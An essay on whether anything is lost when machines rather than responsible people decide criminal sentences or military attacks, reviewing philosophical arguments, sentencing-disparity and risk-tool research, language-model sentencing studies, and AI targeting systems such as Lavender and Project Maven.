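# Machines That Sentence or Kill, and What Is Lost When No Responsible Agent Decides

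## The complaint, the sceptic's reply and the two cases

Courts and armed forces now use machines in some of their gravest decisions. In several American jurisdictions, judges consult risk assessment tools before sentencing. These are statistical programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Governments are developing and using autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a human approving each one. Most of the public argument concerns mistakes, such as a program wrongly scoring a defendant as dangerous or a weapon taking a family car for a military vehicle. Moral and legal philosophers have also asked whether, even if the machines made no mistakes, it would matter in itself to the person sentenced or killed that a machine decided.

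John Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, has a sceptic challenge the view that something is lost when no responsible agent decides. If the sentence is fair, or the attack lawful, what can the offender or the enemy soldier complain of merely because no human decided it? The sceptic suspects "nostalgia masquerading as an ethical qualm".

Tasioulas answers tentatively that decisions about another person's life or liberty are so significant that something of value is lost when nobody who can take responsibility makes them. Our standard example of someone who can take responsibility is a human being. On his account, a human judge can understand the offender's plight and empathise with it, and she decides on her own assessment of the reasons for treating him one way or another. The offender can therefore demand those reasons from her and hold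 her to account if they are bad. Tasioulas also values the solidarity between judge and offender as fellow human beings.

Responsibility and empathy can occur separately. A minister can take responsibility for a failed flood barrier without empathising with anybody, and a prison chaplain can empathise with a man without having any say in his sentence. Showing that a machine cannot empathise therefore does not show that nobody is responsible for what it does, or that empathy was owed.

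The worry also arises with much smaller decisions. Tasioulas cites a newspaper report of automated tests that reject job seekers within moments, and of firms that delay the rejection email, presumably so that applicants will think a person read their form. He does not think a human presence is always better, since an elderly person who needs help in the bath may be less embarrassed with a robot. He is mainly concerned with programs that have learned from data and whose decisions nobody can reliably predict, and with decisions that involve a personal evaluation of what someone merits or deserves.

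### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

If a machine sentenced an offender badly, his complaint would have little to do with machines, since he could make the same complaint about a bad human judge. Philosophers therefore grant the sceptic, for argument's sake, that the machine decides as well as a competent human. Under this equal-performance assumption, the offender can no longer say that a human judge would have made fewer errors or shown less bias, so any complaint he still has is about who decides.

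Isaac Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, builds the assumption into a case with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers everything that ought to bear on the type and severity of the punishment and decides for herself. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence, and never uses his own judgement. Taylor thinks something important is lost when judges behave like Joe, because on his view a sentence should express condemnation and Joe's cannot. He concedes that few real judges would surrender their judgement so completely, but the extreme case shows objections that better software would not remove.

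Assuming that the program is as good as human judges leaves open who is to blame for its unjust sentences, since it still passes some, as Judy does. It also leaves open which human standard the program has to meet. Tasioulas distinguishes what people could in principle achieve from what they are likely to achieve, and Taylor adopts the second, lower standard. Some theorists hold that an offender's social deprivation weakens the case for punishing him. A perfect program would allow for that, but human judges mostly do not, so ProTRACTOR need not either. Anyone who applies this standard to the program should also credit judges with only as much empathy and care over reasons as they really show.

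The assumption must also cover only the content of the decisions. Tasioulas counts a machine as functioning well only if it works in a morally appropriate way, which includes not violating moral norms as it operates. If letting a machine pass sentence is itself a violation, no such machine could meet his full standard, and assuming one that did would settle the argument in advance. The sceptic may fairly ask us to suppose only that the prison terms are as just, or the targets as lawful, as those a competent person would have chosen.

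### What a sentence involves

What makes a criminal sentence good depends on what punishment is for, and people disagree about that. On Taylor's account, instrumentalists think punishment is permissible only if it reduces crime enough, whether by holding dangerous people until they are safe to release or by deterring others. Retributivists think a state may punish even when this doesn't reduce crime, for example because the offender deserves it, and most of them want the severity to be proportionate to the wrong. The proportionate severity depends on whether the offender planned the crime, how much harm he did and his motive, and these factors may interact in ways that are hard to reduce to a formula. Others, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, add that punishment expresses a community's disapproval.

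A risk assessment tool covers only a small part of this. COMPAS, the best known, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale, using 137 questions answered either by him or from his criminal record. That score is relevant to how long he might need to be locked up for other people's safety, but not to how wrong his act was. The program that Joe relies on would have to deal with both.

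Legislators set the outer limits of the sentence for each offence, and in many places guidelines narrow them. The judge chooses within the remaining range. Taylor points out that guidelines cannot be applied mechanically, because somebody still has to decide whether a given fact counts as mitigation and then fit the punishment to the case. The judge must also have principled reasons for her choice, if only so that similar offenders receive similar sentences.

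Even a judge who does all this perfectly may find no single correct sentence, because, as Tasioulas observes, the reasons often support a range of punishments rather than one exact amount. Three years and three and a half might both be defensible for the same burglary. Equal performance in sentencing must then mean something like staying within the defensible range and varying within it on a principled basis. Judy and an equally good program could sentence the same burglar differently without either being mistaken. Some see this variation as a flaw and would welcome a machine because it treats like cases alike, while others value it because it lets a judge be merciful.

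### What a lawful attack involves

The law governing the conduct of war requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to a November 2026 summary by the Turkish news outlet Anews. Combatants may attack enemy combatants, unless these have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the hostilities. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage he anticipates. Whether the enemy soldiers deserve to die is irrelevant to this comparison. Competent people can often disagree about proportionality, as they can about the choice of a sentence.

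An enemy soldier is a lawful target because of the side he fights for and what he is doing there, not because of anything he personally deserves. A conscript who has never fired his rifle is as lawful a target as his sergeant. Part of Tasioulas's worry therefore fits the war case poorly, because he is concerned chiefly with decisions that involve some personal evaluation, and a gunner who shells a trench evaluates nobody in it. If the soldier has a complaint, it must differ from the offender's in more than what is at stake.

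Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the part a human plays in choosing the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US Department of Defense counts as autonomous any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Officials describe the human as "out of the loop". With the human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles work this way, even though nobody steers them after launch. Autonomy does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. A remotely piloted drone may have advanced electronics and still leave every decision to its pilot, and some autonomous weapons, Anews notes, use no artificial intelligence at all. The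 person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when, or where.

In September 2026, 128 countries at talks in Geneva agreed on their own definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category is still autonomous, even if a human set the category. The chair distinguished this from an attack whose planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

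The same countries affirmed that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law. They also dropped a reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The remaining case for human control rests on compliance. But if a machine complied with the law as well as a competent soldier, as the equal-performance assumption supposes, a state would need some further reason to insist on the soldier, and the treaty talks have not produced one. In November the states gave their experts two more years and left open whether any eventual rules will be binding.

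### Advising, being followed and deciding alone

"A machine decided" can describe quite different arrangements. A program may advise, as when a judge gives the COMPAS score some weight along with everything else and sentences as she thinks right. A program may also decide alone, as it would if its output took effect as the sentence with no judge involved, and as it does whenever an autonomous weapon fires. Joe's case falls between these two. He is formally a judge who takes advice and has full power to ignore it, but he always defers, so the program settles every sentence. Taylor holds Joe responsible for the policy of deferring but not for the content of any particular sentence that follows from it.

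Many real judges probably fall somewhere between Judy and Joe. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, could move them closer to Joe without their noticing. The military categories are ambiguous in the same way. A weapon counts as having a human in the loop if an operator selects its targets, but an officer who approves a program's proposed targets one after another has selected them only in a weak sense.

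Armed forces are also moving along this scale. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried in June 2026, described a revised American targeting doctrine. The drafters contrast current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. An official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

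### Three ways of being responsible

Tasioulas's answer depends on there being an agent who "can take responsibility", a phrase that covers at least three things. Suppose a pupil gets a C for an essay. Her usual teacher was ill, and a substitute, who has since left the school, read the essay and chose the mark. The C is attributable to the substitute because it expresses her judgement and what she values in an essay. The usual teacher has since reread the essay and let the mark stand. He did not choose it, but he is answerable for it because he stands behind it and the pupil can properly ask him for the reasons. Now suppose instead that a clerk in the school office had swapped two pupils' essays and the C belonged to somebody else. The clerk is accountable, since he is open to blame and has to put the matter right, even though he judged neither essay.

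Accountability in this sense matters mostly when something has gone wrong. The other two apply equally to a correct decision, so the argument relies heavily on them once we assume that the machine performs as well as a person. An offender who received a fair sentence has no error to correct, but he may still want to know who judged him, or who will explain the judgement to him.

Philosophers do not always separate authorship from answerability. Taylor borrows Gary Watson's contrast between accountability and attributability, in which an agent to whom an action is attributable is "an author of her conduct" and therefore answerable for it. By that test, the sentences are not Joe's own and he is not answerable for them. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values, and it would make no sense to ask him to justify each one, though we could ask why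 he relied on the program. Taylor admits that people's intuitions differ about whether Joe deserves blame when a generally reliable program makes a mistake, and he does not rest his case on them. The case of the marked essay shows why authorship and answerability are worth separating. The usual teacher answers for a mark that a substitute decided, so it is at least a fair question whether Joe could answer for a sentence that a program decided.

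### Whether something is lost, and whether that makes it wrong

Someone may accept everything Tasioulas says about what a human judge provides and still favour the machine. Tasioulas himself separates the claim that something of value is lost from the claim that courts or armies therefore act wrongly in using the machine. A council that closes a village school to pay for a better one in the next town destroys something valuable but may still be right to do so.

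How far apart the two claims are depends on how much weight the human element has. It might be one consideration among many or an obligation, perhaps one that corresponds to a right. Tasioulas mentions a proposal from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, for a human right to meaningful human contact, and a UNESCO report that rejects autonomous weapons on the principle that machines should not make life-or-death decisions about people. He commits to neither. He thinks the weight of the human element varies with the task. It may be close to nothing in diagnosing cancer, since the patient needs the most accurate diagnosis. In criminal sentencing, he finds it intelligible to give the human element some weight even if sentences become less sound overall.

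That last remark goes beyond the equal-performance assumption, because it implies accepting a human judge who does worse. Worse decisions would harm the offenders who got unjust sentences and the victims of those released too soon. In war the harm could be greater, and it might fall on people who had no part in the fighting. If autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army that kept the decision in human hands for the enemy combatant's sake would hit more civilians as a result.

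## Whether machines sentence as well as judges

Some lawyers and philosophers think a well-built program would sentence better than judges now do, not just equally well. Their argument starts from how often judges disagree.

### How much judges differ

Ryberg's *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) collects some of the evidence that judges sentence similar cases differently. Over four years in Nebraska, one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague gave in similar cases. Researchers found comparable gaps in Massachusetts and California, and in several Western countries outside the United States. Some evidence suggests that individual judges are also inconsistent in their own sentencing. Ryberg's *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites studies showing that courts in the United States and elsewhere treat black and brown people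 more harshly.

The best-known evidence of this kind is also the weakest. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after the judges had stopped to eat. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the cases were not heard in random order. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and they tended to hear prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, at the end. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner added that granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce a similar pattern. Hunger may still have some effect, but supporters of machine sentencing shouldn't rely on this study.

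*Predicting Proportionality* (Chiao 2018) proposes a fairly modest remedy, an algorithm that would learn from a jurisdiction's past cases and predict what sentence its judges would consider proportionate in the case at hand. The judge would see the prediction and could depart from it, but would have to give reasons either way. Her sentence would then become part of the data. Chiao expects sentences to keep varying, but within a narrower range around the same average.

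Others would go further. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) points out that a court has already settled the facts by the time it sentences, so a program would not need to work out which witnesses were lying, and that fixed or presumptive penalties already make many sentences calculable within a range. It concedes that programmers may fail to capture what experienced judges know, and that the sentences could then be too harsh or too lenient. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, thinks people are bad at weighing many factors at once. They use mental shortcuts and rationalise the answer afterwards, whereas a program can apply any number of weights consistently.

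Critics reply that such programs are opaque and carry forward whatever prejudice shaped the arrest records they use. But judges use arrest records too, and nobody can inspect a judge's intuitions. Chiao insists that we compare the machine with the courts we have, not with an ideal that no court has reached. In response, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing: Humans against Machines* accepts that an incremental gain over present courts would be worth having, but objects that we cannot call a change a gain until we know what ideal we are aiming for.

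### Bias and noise

Statisticians divide error into two parts, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein brought the division to a wide readership in their book *Noise* (2021). Bias is the distance between the average decision and the right one. Noise is the spread of the decisions around their own average, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. To get the overall error, take the gap between each decision and the right one, square it, and average the squares. The result always obeys a simple formula:

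mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose that the right sentence for a certain burglary is four years, and that three judges would give two, four and six years. Their average is four, so their bias is zero. They miss by two, zero and two years, so their mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67, all of it noise. A program that always gives five years has a bias of one year and no noise, so its mean squared error is 1. The program's error is much lower than the judges' as a group, even though it never gives the right sentence and one of the judges does.

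The program's advantage depends on the right sentence being four years. If burglary of this kind deserves less, the same sentences score quite differently:

| Right sentence | Error of the judges (2, 4 and 6 years) | Error of the program (always 5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 + 2.67 = 2.67 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 3 years | 1 + 2.67 = 3.67 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 2 years | 4 + 2.67 = 6.67 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The program has the smaller error if the right sentence is longer than three years and two months, and the judges do if it is shorter. The judges' noise is 2.67 in every row because measuring the spread of their sentences doesn't require knowing the right one, as measuring bias does. In a study that measures only consistency, almost any program will therefore look better than almost any bench of judges, even if the program is consistently unjust.

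### Volokh's test

The American law professor Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks courts could choose between judges and machines without first agreeing on the right answers. An AI and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would evaluate the opinions without knowing which came from the machine. If the AI did at least as well as the average human contestant, it would be good enough for the job. It need not match the best judges, since courts could not hire only the best judges anyway.

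Volokh would have the panel score the opinions on whether they persuade rather than whether they are correct, because experts disagree about what is correct and a single expert will often find several outcomes defensible. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded her of its result, including discretionary choices such as the length of a sentence. The AI would draft the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and then pick the one most likely to persuade. Volokh thinks an AI judge would need to give persuasive explanations to be credible. For findings of fact, he proposes a different contest, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

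Volokh tells us to judge the output and ignore the method, which comes close to turning the equal-performance assumption into a test. But the test could miss both bias and noise. Retired judges who all think burglary deserves five years will find an opinion for five years persuasive, even if they are all wrong, so an AI could pass by sharing the profession's bias. If the panel finds a range of outcomes defensible, a contestant could also persuade it that one burglar should get two years and, in the next case, that a nearly identical burglar should get six. To catch this noise, the organisers would have to include many similar cases and compare the sentences. Volokh's test suits disputes about what a statute means better than decisions about how long somebody should spend in prison, because being right about a statute is little more than convincing competent lawyers.

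### Predicting who will reoffend

One part of sentencing, forecasting what a person will do, can be checked against what happens later, such as whether a defendant on bail turns up for trial or the police rearrest a released offender. Rearrest is an imperfect sign of reoffending, but researchers can use it to score forecasts. Most of the evidence on machines in criminal courts concerns forecasts of this kind.

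Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review how well these tools predict reoffending. The usual measure is the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS, have scored between 0.64 and 0.73. For tools that courts use at sentencing, studies of more than 500 people give figures from 0.57 to 0.75. The tools therefore do better than guessing, but they rank many pairs in the wrong order. They are also simpler than the talk of artificial intelligence suggests. Most add up weighted factors such as age and criminal record, and the review found only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

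In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges must receive a warning before they use COMPAS scores at sentencing (Harvard Law Review, 2017). Also in 2016, ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk, against 28 per cent of black ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its scores meant the same thing for everyone, because black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate.

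Both were right, for arithmetical reasons. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 of the first group will reoffend but only 20 of the second. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In each group, 60 per cent of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give its scores the same meaning for each group and also have the same error rates for each.

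The same constraint applies to a judge who forecasts risk in her head. Nobody could run ProPublica's analysis on the Florida judges, because judges do not write down a score for each defendant, so the dispute never produced the comparison Chiao asks for. It did show that somebody has to choose between kinds of fairness, and that using a program makes that choice visible.

Two later studies did compare machines with judges, and they reached opposite results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the outcomes for defendants whom New York City judges had released between 2008 and 2013. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers used differences between judges, who drew broadly similar cases but were not equally lenient. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had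 released, let the algorithm choose whom else to detain until it was as strict as the strict judges, and compared the results. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. It could do better than the judges while also reducing the share of minority defendants in jail.

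A model that only predicted the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, as we would expect if noise caused much of their error. This result is the best support for Chiao's proposal, though it comes from bail, not sentencing.

The other study was a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that combines nine factors. In 1,891 cases, the case number determined whether the judge saw the score before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Seeing the score did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. The score alone did worse than the judge with or without it, mainly because following it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have behaved well if released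 on a signature.

The New York algorithm was far more flexible than a nine-factor checklist, and it outperformed the judges only in a simulation. The Wisconsin judge was deciding real cases and had information the score left out. Generalising from either case would be rash. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of such comparisons as mixed and find that giving judges a score has so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most.

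Even for forecasts, the more accurate method is not always the better one. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, compares risk tools with tests for Covid-19. A false positive kept a healthy person at home for a few days, while a false negative let an infected person mix with others, so a somewhat less accurate test with fewer false negatives could be better. In court, a false positive may mean extra months in prison, and how bad that is depends on whether they take the offender beyond the punishment his crime deserves. Comparing forecasts therefore depends on a view about just punishment as well as on error counts.

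### Language models on the bench

A language model can write a judgment, whereas a risk tool produces a number, so researchers can give the model the same tasks as a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experimenters varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and changing its instructions did not make it behave more like a judge.

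The same pair followed this up in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, far more often than the judges did.

By the law's own standards, the models did better in both experiments, because a defendant's charm should not affect whether an appeal succeeds. Posner and Saran nevertheless argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judgement, not try to reproduce it. Both experiments tested legal reasoning rather than sentencing, in cases designed so that the researchers could tell which considerations ought to count.

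Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of machine sentencing in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 judgments from Chinese criminal courts and changed, one at a time, details that should make no difference, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which the law makes the detail relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery trial. Using 65 kinds of detail, they produced 177,100 versions of the facts and asked 16 language models for a sentence in each. They counted a model as inconsistent if its sentence changed when the detail did, and as biased if the sentence kept moving in the same direction. They found both faults across the models, and bias was strongest for personal characteristics.

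The study measured accuracy by how close a model came to the real court's sentence, and the more accurate models were more biased. One plausible explanation is that models that imitate courts more closely also imitate their prejudices. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than today's, although the newer ones were no fairer than the older ones. Chiao's comparison also requires results from human judges, but none sentenced the altered cases, so we cannot tell whether their sentences would have changed less.

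Two studies from the second half of 2026 bear on the question indirectly. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for the reasonable or ideal amount of 25 things, including how many weeks someone should wait for a criminal trial and how many minutes a traffic stop should last. Each model answered each question twenty times. The models mostly stayed within the range of the human answers, but they clustered much more tightly and leaned towards the government and companies. Their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. In the terms of the formula, the models had less noise and perhaps a shared bias. When judges differ, an offender may get a lenient one, or an appeal court may disagree with the sentence. If every court used the same model, or models this similar, the same mistakes would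 affect every offender.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in real, signed contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. A sentencing researcher could copy the method by hiding the sentence in old judgments and asking a model to predict it. However, the parties to a contract settle their deal by signing it, so the hidden clause is the right answer by definition. A judge's sentence may be unjust, so a model that predicted every hidden sentence would only have shown that it could predict judges.

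### What "better" would mean

Chiao's algorithm predicts what judges would decide, as does any model that learns from past sentences. Ryberg objects that such a model inherits whatever is wrong with those sentences, including faults other than racial bias. Most retributivists who have written on the matter think courts punish too severely. One of the most influential, Andreas von Hirsch, holds that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison. If they are right, Chiao's proposal would make sentences more consistent but still too severe.

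If the three judges who give two, four and six years all follow a program that predicts their average, every burglar gets four. If the right sentence is two years, the man who would have got six is better off by two years, and the man who would have got two is worse off by two. The burglars still serve two years too many on average, as they did before the change.

The formula nevertheless gives an improvement, from 6.67 to 4, because it squares the errors. Four years too many therefore count as four times as bad as two years too many. Ryberg considers the idea that each extra day is worse the further an offender is past his just sentence, but he knows of nobody who has developed or defended it. The idea is not absurd, since a fourth excess year may well wreck a life that could have survived two. But it is a moral claim that anyone who uses the formula to compare sentences has already accepted.

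Chiao also replies that treating like cases alike has some value even when all the sentences are too long. Ryberg grants that many people find this attractive, but objects that no one knows how to weigh equal treatment against getting the level right. If a reform made sentences slightly less excessive but much more uneven, we could not say whether it was an improvement. That is a real difficulty, but Chiao's reform is meant to keep the average sentence the same and reduce the spread. If equality between offenders counts for anything, that is a gain, whatever its exact weight. The reply is weaker in the longer run, because each sentence the program influences is added to its data. An excessive average could then become harder to shift than it is now, when individual judges can drift away from it.

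Ryberg's wider question, in a paper on comparing algorithms, is how anyone could tell that a machine sentences well enough to replace a judge. One test is whether its sentences match those of human judges. But if a prejudiced judge would give eight months where six were right, a program that gave six would fail the test for being correct. Another is whether its sentences accord with the best ethical theory of punishment. This test is hard to dispute but almost impossible to apply, because philosophers disagree about which theory is best and few of the theories yield actual numbers. Those who want punishment to reduce crime lack the evidence to say how much punishment achieves this. Retributivists mostly say that worse crimes should receive heavier sentences, which a state could satisfy by giving thieves 25 years and murderers more. A simpler test favors whichever method punishes less, on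 the ground that courts now punish too much, but it doesn't settle which is better when a program is more lenient to burglars and harsher to fraudsters.

Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, suggested a way around the disagreement. He would ask experts with different views of punishment what each sentence should be, take the average or the median, and prefer the method that comes closest to it. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, likes the idea but doubts that it will help much. Some experts would not use prison at all for crimes that others would punish with prison, and there is no average of a prison term and community service. If one expert's theory implies one year and another's implies three, a sentence of two years is wrong according to both. Many experts could not name a figure at all. But Douglas offers his criterion only as a rule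 of thumb, and for that purpose it seems better than Ryberg allows. If the experts' answers range from one year to three, a program that regularly gives eight has failed, even though the average may not be a just sentence according to any of them.

Ryberg accepts that we can reject a program with absurd results, such as a life sentence for every tenth thief. His difficulty is in judging the plausible programs that remain, and it persists if the program only advises. To tell whether the advice had improved its sentences, a court would have to compare sentences with and without it, and it would still lack a measure of which were better. This gives little support to defenders of human judges, who have no better way to show that the judge's eight months were right and the program's six were wrong.

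Thomsen agrees that training on past sentences would be practically pointless, and proposes that people write the rules by hand, based on a theory of just punishment. A judge would still decide, for instance, whether there were mitigating circumstances, and the program would calculate what followed. Where theories conflict, the program would combine them, weighting each by its credibility. This makes the choice of theory explicit, but in practice politicians would make that choice. A legislature that wanted to look tough could lengthen every sentence in the country by changing a few weights, with no judges to soften the result. Because of this risk, Thomsen suspects that we may do better not to try automated sentencing, though he thinks it is permissible in principle.

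## What machines decide in war, and how well

Judges' sentences are public, but armies keep most of their targeting records secret. Outsiders learn about machines in war from official statements, leaks, interviews and counts by groups that monitor civilian harm. This evidence shows fairly clearly which parts of an attack machines now perform, but much less clearly how well they perform them.

### The steps of an attack

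Military planners call the steps in a strike the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes how an army finds an object, determines its position and identity, tracks it, chooses a weapon, fires, and assesses the damage. When people coordinated these steps by hand, the first shot could come 15 to 20 minutes after a sighting. Software can now pick out vehicles and positions in drone video, follow them as they move, and help choose the weapon. The ministry says the software can save analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend studying images.

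In practice, judging whether the attack would be lawful happens at several points on this list rather than as a separate step. Confirming that a lorry belongs to the enemy army largely settles whether it is a lawful target, and the choice of weapon affects how many bystanders will die. Whoever approves the strike has to weigh the rest. Ukraine's ministry says that the final decision stays with a human, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promises the same in a clip that opens Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. An army could keep that promise and still let software answer most of the legal question before the human looks at it.

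### Programs that recommend targets

The most detailed account of a program that proposes people to kill is *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), which the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants (Fortune, 2024). In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army let them adopt its lists without thoroughly checking the reasons for each name. According to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, one officer said staff were often a "rubber stamp". They spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army usually bombed the men at home at night, when their families were there.

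The Israeli army denied much of this. In a reply that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, it described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it also denied using any AI system to identify militants and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A database that cross-references sources could easily produce a ranked list of suspects, so the accounts conflict less about the software than about whether officers looked at the evidence before approving a name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

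The American counterpart is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to infer that the men inside were fighters.

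By 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Maven had grown from an image recogniser into a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence. The software company Palantir built the platform, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this isn't how long each decision took, because many people worked in parallel and planners had listed some of the targets long before. Preparation has certainly become faster. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about a thousand targets, and that in the Iran war one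 person planned twice as many in two weeks.

On the first day of that war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to United Nations and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Many people suspected AI. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts were at fault because they had failed to notice that the school had separated from a neighbouring naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that one analyst did notice in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached the commanders.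 Several later reviews of the building left the database unchanged.

Minab therefore isn't good evidence that machines choose targets badly. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have avoided the error, since a search of Iranian business listings was enough to turn up the school. The strike is better evidence that human review can fail for years at a time. People were supposed to check the target in the day or two beforehand, and military lawyers had access to the list.

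Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now! that the line between software that recommends targets and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice". She blames automation bias and time pressure. She cites an Associated Press investigation, which reported that an Israeli system mistranslated the Arabic for a payment as a "payload" and added people to a target list. Someone caught the mistake, which shows that a human check can work when the checker has time and knowledge.

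### Weapons that select and strike alone

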